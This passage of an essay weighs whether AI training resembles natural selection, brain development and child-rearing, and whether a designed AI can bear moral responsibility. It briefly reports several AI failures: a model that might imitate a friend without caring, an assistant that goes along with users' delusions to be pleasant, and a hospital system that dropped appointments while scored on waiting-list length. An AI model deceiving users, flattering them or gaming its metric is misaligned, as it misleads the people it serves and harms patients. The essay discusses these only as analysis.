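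These numbers are very rough, since nobody knows what should count as one update of a brain, but the gap is so large that they could be badly wrong without affecting the argument. Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which began to preserve some of the enormous amount of learning that had been going to waste. AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one big training run and keep the result. They start each new model from scratch, but each uses several times more computing power than the last, so he thinks saving all the earlier work would give a far smaller boost than culture gave us.

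Pope says that to repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a learner whose internal rewards did not refer to what the developer wanted, let it do billions of times more learning than the process that built it, and never intervene while it learned. He compares evolution to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers have nothing to learn when its cars explode.

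He also mentions in a note that evolution doesn't intervene when someone learns the wrong things. This may matter more to the comparison with training than his arithmetic does. If a teenager decides to become a celibate monk, natural selection won't correct him, and he will just leave no children.

Pope also objects to the popular description of people as systems "trained" in the ancestral environment and "deployed" in the modern one. A child who grows up in a city learns in the city. Pope therefore regards ancient and modern humans as separate training runs, whereas a deployed model is the same one that was trained. This is a good objection to many examples, though I doubt it rules out the taste for sugar.

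 What outlasted the old environment in that case is an inborn reward, and selection did put it there.

### The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It*

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution in their book to argue that AI developers won't get what they train for. Natural selection favoured people who had children, yet people went on to invent contraception. Critics attacked this comparison before the book came out, and *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a companion piece to the book finished in August 2025, accepts that the two processes differ in important ways. Models learn from human text and artificial challenges, not from life in a band of hunter-gatherers. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, while natural selection acts through a small genome and could add only a few bits of information to it in each generation of our ancestors.

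Yudkowsky and Soares think that these differences make matters worse. A genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. In their account, natural selection therefore sometimes made people really care about their friends, because that was a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so it might produce a model that talks like a friend without caring. This is speculative, and If Anyone Builds It admits that biologists are still guessing about how such feelings evolved. The argument also supports much of Pope's case, because if the details of natural selection mattered this much to how we turned out, we can't learn much from our history about how a model will turn out.

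The remaining claim, that both processes blindly adjust a system's insides until its outward behaviour meets some requirement, seems correct, and it is enough to support a modest warning. Byrnes gives a version of this warning in his answer to CuriousApe11, where he says that a system that learns from rewards needn't end up wanting to maximise them, or even knowing what they are. He thinks evolution is a perfectly good example of this, but that other examples would work too.

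In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, the pessimist Doomimir gives a less modest reply. He grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but denies that the differences affect the lessons he draws. He keeps citing human evolution because it is the only known case of an outer process producing a general intelligence inside it. That is a good reason to study human evolution, but it doesn't answer Pope, who asks whether the mechanism behind that case is also present in AI training.

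Another response to the book, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, compares training a model to breeding dogs. Developers choose the texts a model is trained on and design its later rewards and practice environments, much as the people who turned wolves into dogs controlled the conditions in which the animals lived and bred. The results with dogs were fairly reassuring, since many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. But the essay admits that a superintelligent dog might replace us with owners it liked better. It also notes that breeders have to wait for a useful variation to turn up, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example, so in that respect training is more like learning in a brain.

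The essay keeps the breeding comparison because nobody chooses what a brain finds rewarding, whereas a developer can reward whatever they like. Bullying and cheating can feel good, and anyone bringing up a child has to work against that. The essay calls the developer's choice of reward "complete control", which is true of the reward but not of the resulting behaviour. Its own example is an assistant that goes along with a user's delusions because its makers also trained it to be enjoyable to talk to.

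If breeding is the closest biological match for AI training, the claim that nature trained us is harder to defend. When people bred dogs from wolves, they chose which animals to breed from, while nature supplied the variation among them.

### One step of each

Natural selection mathematically resembles gradient descent, and a small example shows how closely.

Take a network with a single weight, *w*, and suppose its error is (*w* − 3)². The best value is 3, and the weight is now at 1. The slope of the error is 2(*w* − 3), which is −4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives

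new weight = 1 − 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4

Now take a population of animals that vary in some trait, *z*. The trait follows a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. An animal's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring up to some constant, is exp(−(*z* − 3)²). Fitness is highest at 3 here too, and an animal at 1.5 leaves nearly six times as many offspring as an animal at 1. Assume that offspring have exactly the same trait value as their parents. For a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *V*, this fitness function gives

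new mean = (*m* + 6*V*) / (1 + 2*V*) = 1.6 / 1.2 ≈ 1.33

No animal changed. The mean moved because animals nearer to 3 had more offspring.

We can also use a slope to predict how far the mean moves. The logarithm of fitness is −(*z* − 3)², which is the network's error with the sign reversed. Its slope at the mean is 4, and multiplying by the variance gives a move of 0.4, to 1.4. Gradient descent gives the same answer, with the step size in place of the variance. The prediction is a little too high because the animals are spread out and the slope gets gentler closer to 3. If the variance were only 0.01, the mean would move to 1.039, and the prediction would be 1.04.

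Lande (1976), in *Natural Selection and Random Genetic Drift in Phenotypic Evolution*, derived a general equation that removes the error:

change in mean = heritability × variance × slope of the log of *mean* fitness

The slope is how much the population's average fitness would change for a small change in its mean trait. In the example the slope is 4/1.2, or about 3.33, so the equation gives a move of 0.33, which is exactly right. Heritability, which the example set at 1, measures how much of the parents' advantage shows up in their offspring. If it were 0.5, the mean would reach only about 1.17, and if it were 0, the mean would not move. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* explains that selection within one generation changes the next only if the variation is heritable.

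Heritable variation therefore corresponds to the step size, although an engineer sets the step size, while the amount of variation in a population depends on its history. The analogy is weaker still with many traits. According to *Adaptive landscapes, genetic distance and the evolution of quantitative characters*, the effect of selection then depends on the slope and on a table of how the traits vary together. Selection for one trait can also change another, as Granny's preference for expensive zinnias changed their roots. The simplest kind of gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight and has no such table.

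### When the resemblance fails

Lande's equation assumes an infinitely large population, a trait that follows a bell curve with a steady variance, and a fixed fitness for each value of the trait. Real populations are finite, so chance also changes the trait's mean. Lande found that chance alone had a significant probability of producing changes at least as fast as those seen in the teeth of fossil mammals, even in very large populations.

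Fitness isn't always fixed either. Suppose that larger animals win fights over mates. Selection then favours size, but an animal of any given size wins fewer fights as the others get larger. Lande shows that such a population can end up with animals larger than is best for them, and with a lower average fitness than it had before. Gradient descent on a fixed error, with small enough steps, doesn't increase that error. So natural selection doesn't always improve a score, even an unintended one, and "nature trained us to reproduce" is at best a rough summary.

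*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies the resemblance by training a network with random mutations. The procedure adds a small random number to every weight at once, then measures the loss. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the change. If the loss has risen, it keeps the change with probability exp(−β × the rise in loss), so a larger β makes keeping it less likely. Otherwise it restores the old weights and tries again.

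They proved that, for very small mutations, this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. Over many runs from the same starting point, the noise averages out, and the network moves down the slope with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. In the strictest version, which never accepts a rise in loss, the network still moves downhill, but its average step is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is. For the weight at 1, with mutations of about 0.01, that average is roughly 0.004, so it would take about a hundred attempted mutations to cover the 0.4 that gradient descent covered in one step. The physicists also found the same correspondence in simulations of shallow and deep networks, with mutations that were small but not vanishingly so.

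This result is further from biology than the word "neuroevolution" suggests. Whitelam and colleagues follow one network, which has no rivals or offspring. Their procedure looks more like one person tinkering with a machine and undoing the changes that didn't help. They also note that the match with simple gradient descent does not hold for methods that use interacting populations or change the network's layout.

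Buckman is right that both processes make small local improvements, and that calculating the slope directly is a far more efficient way to make them. But gradient descent changes a single network, while Lande's equation describes change in the average trait of a population of animals, each of which keeps the trait it was born with. The match between the equations therefore gives us no reason to say that selection trained any of the animals.

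### What a trainer chooses

In the worked example, the network's error and the animals' fitness have almost the same formula, but they have different origins. The best weight is 3 because somebody decided what would count as an error. The best trait value might be 3 because of the size of the local seeds. The mathematics starts once the formula is in place, so it leaves out most of what a trainer does:

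- A trainer picks the objective. The makers of the hospital system scored it on the length of the waiting list, and they could have scored it on how quickly urgent patients were seen. Nobody decided that frogs should count as successful when they leave many tadpoles.
- A trainer chooses the data. The makers could have included practice cases in which a scan was urgent. Our ancestors had to deal with whatever weather and predators came along.
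- A trainer inspects the result. Even without understanding the weights, the makers could have checked which appointments went missing. Natural selection has no stage at which anyone checks a frog.
- A trainer can stop or retrain. The makers could have gone back to an earlier saved version, changed the score and started again. Selection never restores an extinct species because its replacement turned out badly.

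Developers increasingly hand some of this work to other AI systems. Pope mentions methods in which a language model rewrites text and then trains on it. He thinks that training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. If so, the choice of data strongly affects how the model behaves. He is less confident about the long-run effects of training models on other models' output. But somebody still chose to set up the process this way and can change it. These choices have no counterpart in natural selection, and they bear on whether the comparison excuses an AI system's makers.

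They do have a counterpart in childhood. Parents choose a school, forbid some films and praise a child for sharing, and they act when they notice that the child has started telling lies. Pope describes earlier generations as providing better "training data" for later ones. The second speaker in the hospital case should therefore have said "your parents trained you". That comparison is more accurate than the one with nature, though it gives up the idea that nobody directed our training.

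Even so, parents have much less power than developers. They can offer ice cream as a reward, but they can't decide whether the child likes ice cream. They see only a small part of what the child sees, and less every year as the child starts to choose friends and books without them. And if the child's character gets much worse between the ages of eight and twelve, they can't go back to a saved copy of the eight-year-old.

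## How much of a nervous system is built before learning

Newborn babies can breathe, suck, cry and turn towards a touch on the cheek, and they like sweet tastes. A network with random weights can do nothing useful until somebody trains it. If people start life with much more than such a network does, a good deal of what "nature" gave them was neither training nor anything like it.

### Too small for a wiring list

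Khan and Venkatesan, in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, give the usual counts for a human: about 3.2 billion letters of DNA in the genome, 86 billion nerve cells in the brain, and 100 trillion connections (synapses) between them. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter can carry two bits, and the genome can hold at most 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

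Suppose that it simply listed the target of every connection. Picking out one cell from 86 billion takes log₂(86 billion), or about 36.3 bits, so the whole list would need

10¹⁴ × 36.3 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 450 terabytes, or roughly 570,000 times what the genome can hold. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" and uses it to argue against treating animals as blank slates. He puts the shortfall at a million times or more, although his rounder counts give about 600,000. The argument works with either figure. Both figures leave out the strength of each connection and rest on the generous assumption that the whole genome is used to wire the brain.

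In a small enough animal, the genome could hold a full list of the connections between nerve cells. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a complete table of which cells connect to which would take about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

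The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it has to supply rules instead. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire a grid of any size, and more complicated rules can depend on what kind of cell each neighbour is. Because a short rule can determine every connection in a huge pattern, experience doesn't have to supply everything the genome leaves out. But a small genome cannot specify a large arbitrary pattern, in which no connection helps predict the next. The wiring of a large brain must therefore be repetitive, partly random or shaped by something outside the genome, and the wiring of human brains seems to be all three.

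Our genome didn't have to be so small. Zador notes that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as large. He suggests that a tight limit on genome size may even be useful, since it favours general rules over details that suit only one situation.

The genome, like the code that sets up an artificial network with random weights, is a short set of rules. The two differ in what they can produce before any learning.

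### How the wiring finds its way

Each nerve cell sends out a fibre, called an axon, which often has to grow some distance to reach the cells it will connect with. A mobile structure at its tip, called the growth cone, detects chemical signals along the way. Some signals attract the axon and others repel it. *Role of Netrin-1 Signaling in Nerve Regeneration* names four classic families of guiding proteins: the netrins, slits, ephrins and semaphorins.

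The neuroscientist Roger Sperry inferred that chemical signals guide axons to their targets long before anyone had identified the proteins involved. He cut a frog's optic nerve and rotated the eye 180 degrees. The nerve grew back, and its axons returned to their original targets in the tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, so the frog looked for things in exactly the wrong direction. If experience had decided where the axons went, they should have ended up wherever they gave the frog useful vision. In *Chemoaffinity in the Orderly Growth of Nerve Fiber Patterns and Connections*, Sperry (1963) explained the result by proposing that axons and their targets carry matching chemical labels.

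Accounts differ on whether the error was permanent. According to *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche*, neither experience nor training could correct the inverted vision. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* says Sperry missed that frogs can eventually correct the wiring. Even if they can, the labels came before the correction.

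Researchers have also grafted a third eye onto a tadpole's head. Its axons competed with those of the other eyes for space in the tectum, and the axons sorted into stripes, much as axons carrying signals from the two eyes do in the brains of cats. *Primary sensory map formations reflect unique needs and molecular cues* explains that the stripes depend on differences in activity between the eyes. Ordinary frogs have no such stripes, and presumably none of their ancestors had a third eye. An inherited list of connections would therefore not have included those of a third eye, but general rules about labels and activity could still guide its wiring.

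### Activity before sight, and pruning

Before a mammal's eye can see, bursts of firing called retinal waves sweep across the retina, making neighbouring cells fire at about the same time. Connections that are active together tend to get stronger, so the waves sharpen a map that the chemical signals have laid out roughly.

Retinal waves make it hard to draw a line between building a brain and training one. Activity adjusts the connections, as it does in learning, but the embryo produces the activity itself. An engineer could do something similar by training a network on patterns generated by a short program before showing it any photographs. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) points out that general-purpose networks can develop local feature detectors from suitably structured data, although engineers usually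 build these in. It suggests that a newborn's visual system might acquire some of its layout this way before birth.

Brains also grow more connections than they keep. Peter Huttenlocher counted synapses in postmortem human brain tissue and found that their density in the visual cortex peaked at about eight months of age, and that about 40 per cent had gone by age eleven. Engineers sometimes prune networks too, and Shuvaev and colleagues cite work in which removing 90 per cent of the weights hardly affected accuracy. But engineers usually prune a trained network so that it needs less computation to run, whereas a child's brain loses connections while the child is still learning, and experience affects which ones survive.

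### Kittens and ferrets

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eyelid of young kittens and opened it two or three months later. Most cells in a normal cat's visual cortex respond to both eyes, but in these kittens almost none responded to the eye that had been closed, and the animals behaved as if they were blind in it. Closing an adult cat's eye for months had no such effect. Kittens were most sensitive to eye closure in their fourth and fifth weeks, when three or four days of it could do serious damage.

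Hubel and Wiesel also recorded from very young kittens that had never seen anything, and many of the kittens' cells already responded to both eyes and preferred edges at particular angles. These connections had formed without visual experience, but kittens needed experience to keep them. Closing both eyes left many more cells responsive than expected from disuse alone, which suggests that the open eye's connections had displaced the closed eye's in the first experiment.

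Mriganka Sur and his colleagues asked how far the input to a piece of cortex determines what it does. In newborn ferrets, they removed the usual targets of axons from the eye and cut off signals from the ear to the auditory thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. Axons from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, so cortex that would normally have handled sound received signals from the retina. Many of its cells came to respond to lines at particular angles, and they formed a map like the one in the visual cortex, though less orderly.

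The researchers later tested whether the ferrets *saw* with this cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain and taught the ferrets to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. During training, they showed the lights only to the normal side. After training, when they showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets generally went to the spout for lights.

### Learning from scratch

Byrnes, who matched a human lifetime with an AI's training run, thinks that most of the cortex learns from scratch, and the ferret results support this view. He estimates that more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume, mainly the cortex and the cerebellum, produces useless output at first and becomes useful only by learning. In his account, the genome still supplies the learning rules, the large-scale layout of the cortex, and inborn circuits in the brainstem and hypothalamus that run reflexes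 and help to determine what feels good.

This division fits the animal experiments. Sperry's axons grew into the midbrain, where Byrnes expects fixed wiring, while Sur's supplied the cortex, where he doesn't. It also fits the arithmetic, because a large sheet of similar learning circuits takes few rules to describe. Zador notes that the visual and auditory cortex have rather similar wiring.

Zador nevertheless thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds that newly hatched turtles head for the sea, and that humans recognise face-like shapes in the womb. Zador's evolutionary explanation is that if one species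 is almost fully competent at birth and another needs a month of practice to reach the same level, more of the first will survive the month.

He also admits that humans spend an unusually long time learning. Many of his examples could depend on circuits outside the cortex, where Byrnes expects innate behaviour anyway. Faces are harder to explain this way, because monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer them at first sight, and people have a region of cortex that specialises in them. But a crude inborn face detector elsewhere in the brain could direct a baby's attention to faces, and the cortex could then learn from what the baby looked at.

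In Zador's account of such cases, the genome provides a scaffold and experience fills it in. Young rats form a map of their surroundings the first time they explore outside the nest, with particular cells active in particular places. The tendency to form the map is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat is. This is compatible with a good deal of learning from scratch. The two men disagree mainly about how detailed the scaffold is, and evidence from ferrets and deer mice can't settle that for the human cortex.

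### Chicks and networks in the same room

If a brain needs detailed built-in knowledge to learn from sparse experience, a network without such knowledge should learn poorly from what a newborn sees. Justin Wood's laboratory has tested this with chicks, which can walk on their first day and don't need parental care.

In one experiment, 35 chicks hatched in the dark, and each then lived alone in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks were fed grain because a heap of grain doesn't hold together like an object. In the second week, the screens showed each chick its own object at one end and an unfamiliar one at the other, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. Chicks imprint on something they see early in life and try to stay near it, so a trial counted as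 correct if the chick spent more of the time with its own object. The chicks recognised their objects as well from the new viewpoints as from the old one. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) reports that chicks could recognise an object from new viewpoints after seeing just three images of it, 15 degrees apart.

To give networks the same experience, Pandey, Lee and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a virtual animal would see as it moved around. They trained randomly initialised networks on these images without labels. Then they froze the weights, trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two objects using the networks' output, and tested it on viewpoints left out of the classifier's training. Networks trained by five different methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, where guessing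 would score 50 per cent.

Some of this success came from the architecture. The networks were convolutional, which means they process nearby parts of an image together and look for the same patterns across the whole image. Without training, a ten-layer network scored 60.1 per cent and a 34-layer one scored 76.1 per cent. The best training method raised the smaller network's score to 88.9 per cent but improved the larger one's by only 4.2 points, so built-in structure and learning could partly substitute for each other.

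*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) had already tested transformers, which don't have this built-in assumption about space. The transformers learned to treat images that came close together in time as similar, and all of them did at least as well as the chicks. The 2024 study found that networks trained this way also tended to do well and badly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

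The match is less exact than it sounds, for several reasons:

- The classifier had help. Nobody told the chicks which object was which, but the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 viewpoints. With only one viewpoint to learn from, it did worse, though still better than chance. The researchers also tried a version without labels, and most of the networks still told the objects apart.
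- Networks trained on head-camera footage of human adults, instead of the chicks' chamber, did about as well. The researchers conclude that a bare room contains enough information to learn from. But those networks had never trained on the chicks' object, so the classifier may have been doing much of the work.
- The networks may have had more practice than it seems. By the laboratory's estimate, a newborn takes in ten images a second while awake, so the 80,000 images used in training amount to about four hours of life, including sleep. The 2023 transformers went through their images a hundred times. At the same rate that would take a chick more than two weeks.
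- The networks didn't choose where to look. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes most such networks as disembodied, passive consumers of data, whereas a chick moves around its chamber and decides what to approach.

Other experiments with chicks show both the need for experience and its limits. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that could recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) concerns the expectation that a thing still exists when it goes out of sight. Some of these chicks lived in a virtual world where hidden objects always turned up in the wrong place, but they still behaved as if hidden objects stayed where they were. A network trained only on that world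 would presumably have learned the opposite.

The comparison therefore shows that a randomly initialized network can learn one visual skill from roughly the visual experience a chick gets. But the experiment on hidden objects suggests that chicks themselves don't start out so unformed.

### Giving a network a genome

Shuvaev and colleagues built a network that starts with inherited structure. Their main example recognises handwritten digits and contains 636,010 adjustable numbers. Each unit has a binary label, like a set of chemical tags. A much smaller "genomic" network takes the labels of any two units and calculates how strong the connection between them should be.

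The researchers trained the large network for a while, then trained the small one to reproduce its weights. They used the small network's output as new starting weights for the large one and repeated the cycle 500 times. The small network had only 1,973 adjustable numbers, about 1/322 as many as the large one. The large network it produced got 94 per cent of digits right before any further training, compared with 10 per cent for random weights and about 98 per cent after ordinary training. A small network with 613 numbers still gave 79 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the weights, the score fell to chance, so the large network's ability depended on which connections were strong, not just on the overall mix of strengths.

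The inherited structure was less useful for learning. On colour photographs, the network started with a higher score but improved no faster than a random one that had reached the same score. Structure inherited from digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothes. However, structure inherited from the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying every weight, although the genome was 92 times smaller than the full set of weights. In a simulated running task, ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs, while the compressed ones learned to run properly. This fits Zador's suggestion that a tight limit on genome size favours general solutions, at least in small simulations.

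In this method, each generation inherits what the previous one learned, which is not how genes work. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this matches Lamarck's theory that animals inherit what their parents acquired in life.

A 2026 preprint from Princeton, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, avoids this step. Each network in a population trains briefly and is then scored. The best scorers produce offspring, which inherit the weights their parents had before training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favours starting weights from which networks learn well. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still couldn't do their task, matching animals and plants with their attributes. But with further training they learned it in about 150 passes through the data, compared with about 1,600 for networks that had not evolved.

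The networks of Shuvaev and colleagues began with more ability but learned no faster, whereas the Princeton networks learned much faster despite beginning with no useful ability. A colt seems to have both advantages, since it can walk within hours of birth and then learns its way around a field.

Two reviewers for the journal eLife had serious doubts about the preprint. One thought it implausible for evolution to pass on a complete set of weights, which a genome is too small to encode. The same reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that were trained briefly, changed at random and trained again without selection, because repeated training alone might explain the result. The other thought the method was probably a rediscovery of earlier work on evolving networks to learn quickly. The preprint has not been revised, so it is weak evidence about what selection adds.

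In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) use a small genomic network for a different purpose. Their main task is to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the last few digits contain an odd number of ones. They begin with one module that handles two digits, then copy it each time the task grows by a digit, much as evolution can duplicate a gene and put the copy to new use. The copied parts stay fixed, but the connections from each module to the next have to differ.

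With modules of 80 units, a network that handles 40 digits has about 243,000 of those connections, and training them directly means adjusting every one. When a small network generates them instead, the number of values to train hardly increases as the task gets longer. In networks with small modules, the generated wiring also withstood random damage better than directly trained wiring. These results support the idea that compact rules can wire a brain made of repeated parts well, though the researchers still chose the tasks, the order of the lessons and the plan to copy modules.

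### Random or pretrained

The comparison with a randomly initialised network fails most clearly for the parts of the brain that work at birth. A newborn can suck, for example, without having to learn how by trial and error. The comparison is better for the cortex, but even there chemical guidance and the brain's own activity have produced a rough layout before the baby opens its eyes. If Byrnes is right, the cortex is comparable to a network with a well-chosen architecture and learning rule, and weights that still need nearly all their training.

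A pretrained model seems closer to a newborn because it already has abilities. Developers can fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and it often learns a new task quickly. Zador recognises the similarity but points out that fine-tuning normally starts from all or most of the earlier network's weights. For a model with 70 billion weights stored at two bytes each, the full set is 140 gigabytes, about 175 times what a human genome can hold.

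Evolution and pretraining pass on different things. A pretrained language model can name the capital of France, while a newborn baby knows no geography but can suck and likes sugar. Fine-tuning usually makes modest changes to a model that has already learned its language, whereas a child still has the whole language to learn. So a pretrained model is a better match for our reflexes and inborn tastes, but for most of what we know, we start out more like a random network. The closest match overall is a small set of rules that produces a partly working network, which then learns the rest. Shuvaev and colleagues have built toy versions of this, but developers don't normally make language models this way.

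Fine-tuning resembles raising a child in one way. If the hospital system's makers had started from another company's pretrained model, they would have been working with dispositions they hadn't put there, as parents do. But the other company would have put them there, or at least could have looked for them before selling the model.

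## Whether being designed removes an AI's responsibility

Neither humans nor AI systems choose the dispositions they start with, but people choose many of the AI's. Hakli and Mäkelä think that, because of this difference, a robot could have every ability of a responsible adult and still not be responsible for what it does. If they are right, engineering affects responsibility in a way that other unchosen influences don't, and the parity argument fails.

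### A robot with every capacity

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can perceive its surroundings, learn from them and act without an operator. The hospital's appointment system is autonomous in this sense, since nobody approves each cancellation. Philosophers usually use the word more strictly, for a person who governs herself by her own values. She can ask whether she wants to have a particular desire, and perhaps get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä hold that moral responsibility requires at least some autonomy of this philosophical kind.

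In most arguments against responsible robots, philosophers name a capacity that responsibility requires and then deny that robots have it. Robert Sparrow, for example, argues that robots can't suffer, which makes it hard to see how anyone could punish them. Hakli and Mäkelä think this is a good strategy in general, but roboticists can reply that they will build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots, as they have about nearly every capacity philosophers have named.

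So they suppose that the engineers have succeeded. Their imagined robot is conscious and has emotions. It knows what its actions will lead to, thinks critically about its values, and adopts the ones it judges to have the best reasons behind them. They still deny that this would be enough to make it responsible. Their argument has the following steps.

1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
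2. Acting on compelled values undermines an agent's autonomy, however well the agent now reasons.
3. A value is compelled if the agent cannot get rid of it and did not arrange to be in that position.
4. Every robot needs some values that engineers put there, because otherwise it would have no motive to do anything, or even to learn.
5. The robot cannot get rid of those values.
6. So those values are compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for actions that stem from them.

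### Ann and Beth

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who supports it with a story about two colleagues. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is just as talented, but she values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about and refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase any competing ones. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann and thoroughly enjoys the work.

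Beth can still think critically about her life, and when she does, she approves of it for the same reasons that Ann approves of hers. Mele nevertheless judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. The two women are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, so the difference must lie in how they came to be that way. Philosophers call a requirement about a person's past a historical condition.

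The story also explains why Hakli and Mäkelä can concede that a robot can reflect critically without changing their conclusion. Beth can do this too, but she now judges her values by standards that the brainwashers installed.

Mele's notion of compulsion applies to "pro-attitudes", which include values and preferences. An attitude is "practically unsheddable" if a person's psychology prevents her from deliberately bringing about conditions in which she could get rid of it or greatly weaken it. Having such an attitude doesn't count against her autonomy if she arranged it herself. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes may never be able to get rid of it, but her case differs from Beth's because she chose it.

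Robots also differ from Beth in that she had a lifetime's worth of values for the brainwashers to erase, whereas a new robot has none. Mele covers this possibility by imagining a devil who creates an agent with some unsheddable values already in place. The devil doesn't bypass the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent has no such control yet, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. He extends this to agents who already exist but cannot yet control their mental lives when somebody engineers their values. Hakli and Mäkelä think this describes robots.

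They don't accept that machine learning makes a difference. A robot may learn to do things that surprise its designers, but something has to guide the learning. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, this guide is the reward function, which determines how much reward each outcome brings. They say that, on Dennett's intentional stance, we should treat this function as a pro-attitude that the robot cannot shed.

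That step is too quick for many current systems, because the reward function belongs to the training procedure. Byrnes warned that the trained system need not have the goal of maximising it, and a finished language model can run without any reward function. Hakli and Mäkelä could instead appeal to whatever lasting preferences training left in the model. Nobody programmed these explicitly, but the model didn't choose them either, and in ordinary use it cannot change the weights that produce them. So their argument survives, though the compelled values may not be the ones the engineers intended.

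### The parity reply

Hakli and Mäkelä themselves raise the obvious reply, known as the parity argument, that people too are products of their DNA, their upbringing and other influences. By 2019 its opponents were calling it the standard objection. Hakli and Mäkelä cited John Sullins's 2006 work on robots as moral agents. Gudmunsen lists several more philosophers who make the argument, including John Danaher, and quotes a 2020 summary by Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe. According to that summary, a condition that excludes machines because somebody designed them does not separate machines from people, and so it threatens the idea that human beings are the model case of moral agents.

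Danaher's own position is mainly about moral status, which concerns how others ought to treat a robot. As Gogoshin (2021) describes it in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, we should grant a robot moral status if it behaves like beings that already have it. On that view, a robot's origin in a factory matters no more than a child's origin in a fertility clinic. But a being can have moral status without being responsible for its actions, as a baby does.

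Gogoshin applies the comparison to responsibility, using upbringing rather than evolution. Parents reward and punish children long before the children can understand why an act is wrong, and the trained behaviour tends to last after the rewards and punishments stop. In that respect people program one another, but the programming is weak because they can still change how they behave. Gogoshin takes up the suggestion that a sufficiently complex robot's programming could be weak in the same way. If so, being programmed would no more prevent the robot from being responsible than it does a person.

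Anthropic makes a parity claim of its own in *Claude's Constitution*: "Everyone's character comes from somewhere." The company hopes that Claude can at least have the kind of freedom that comes from acting in ways that express who it is and that it endorses on reflection. This is a claim about freedom, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone should blame Claude when it does wrong. The company also acknowledges that training on the document shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. Beth's approval of her new life is poor evidence for the same reason. Mele and his critics disagree about whether such approval could still make the values *hers*.

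Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the parity reply mistakes their point, because they never claimed that being determined from outside destroys autonomy. They hold a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do. For them, the *kind* of determination is what matters. They say that an ordinary upbringing can leave people with values of their own but brainwashing can't, and they think that programming is closer to brainwashing.

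Gudmunsen objects that this answer is "mistargeted". It would be a good answer to someone who thought nobody could be responsible in a world where everything has a cause, but many people who use the parity reply are compatibilists too. They challenge their opponents to find something in a robot's history that undermines its responsibility and isn't also in ours. Saying that the kind of determination matters doesn't meet this challenge until somebody specifies which kind.

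Compatibilists disagree about this. Harry Frankfurt thinks responsibility depends on the sort of person someone is now, however they came to be that way, so he would hold even Beth responsible. Philosophers call this a hard-line reply. A soft-line reply says that Beth is not responsible, because her history differs from an ordinary person's in a way that matters. John Martin Fischer gives the soft-line reply when manipulators interfere with an adult and the hard-line reply when somebody designed the agent from the start, because such an agent had no earlier values to override.

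According to Gudmunsen, Mele expects his fellow compatibilists to agree with Fischer about a person someone designed as a zygote. This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who take their theory from Mele. They can still appeal to Mele's example of a devil who gives an agent values it cannot shed.

Gudmunsen's charge is also a little unfair to their 2016 paper, which does say that the damaging kind of determination is the kind that leaves an agent with compelled values. So we can check whether ordinary people have such values.

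### Hunger and the electrical field

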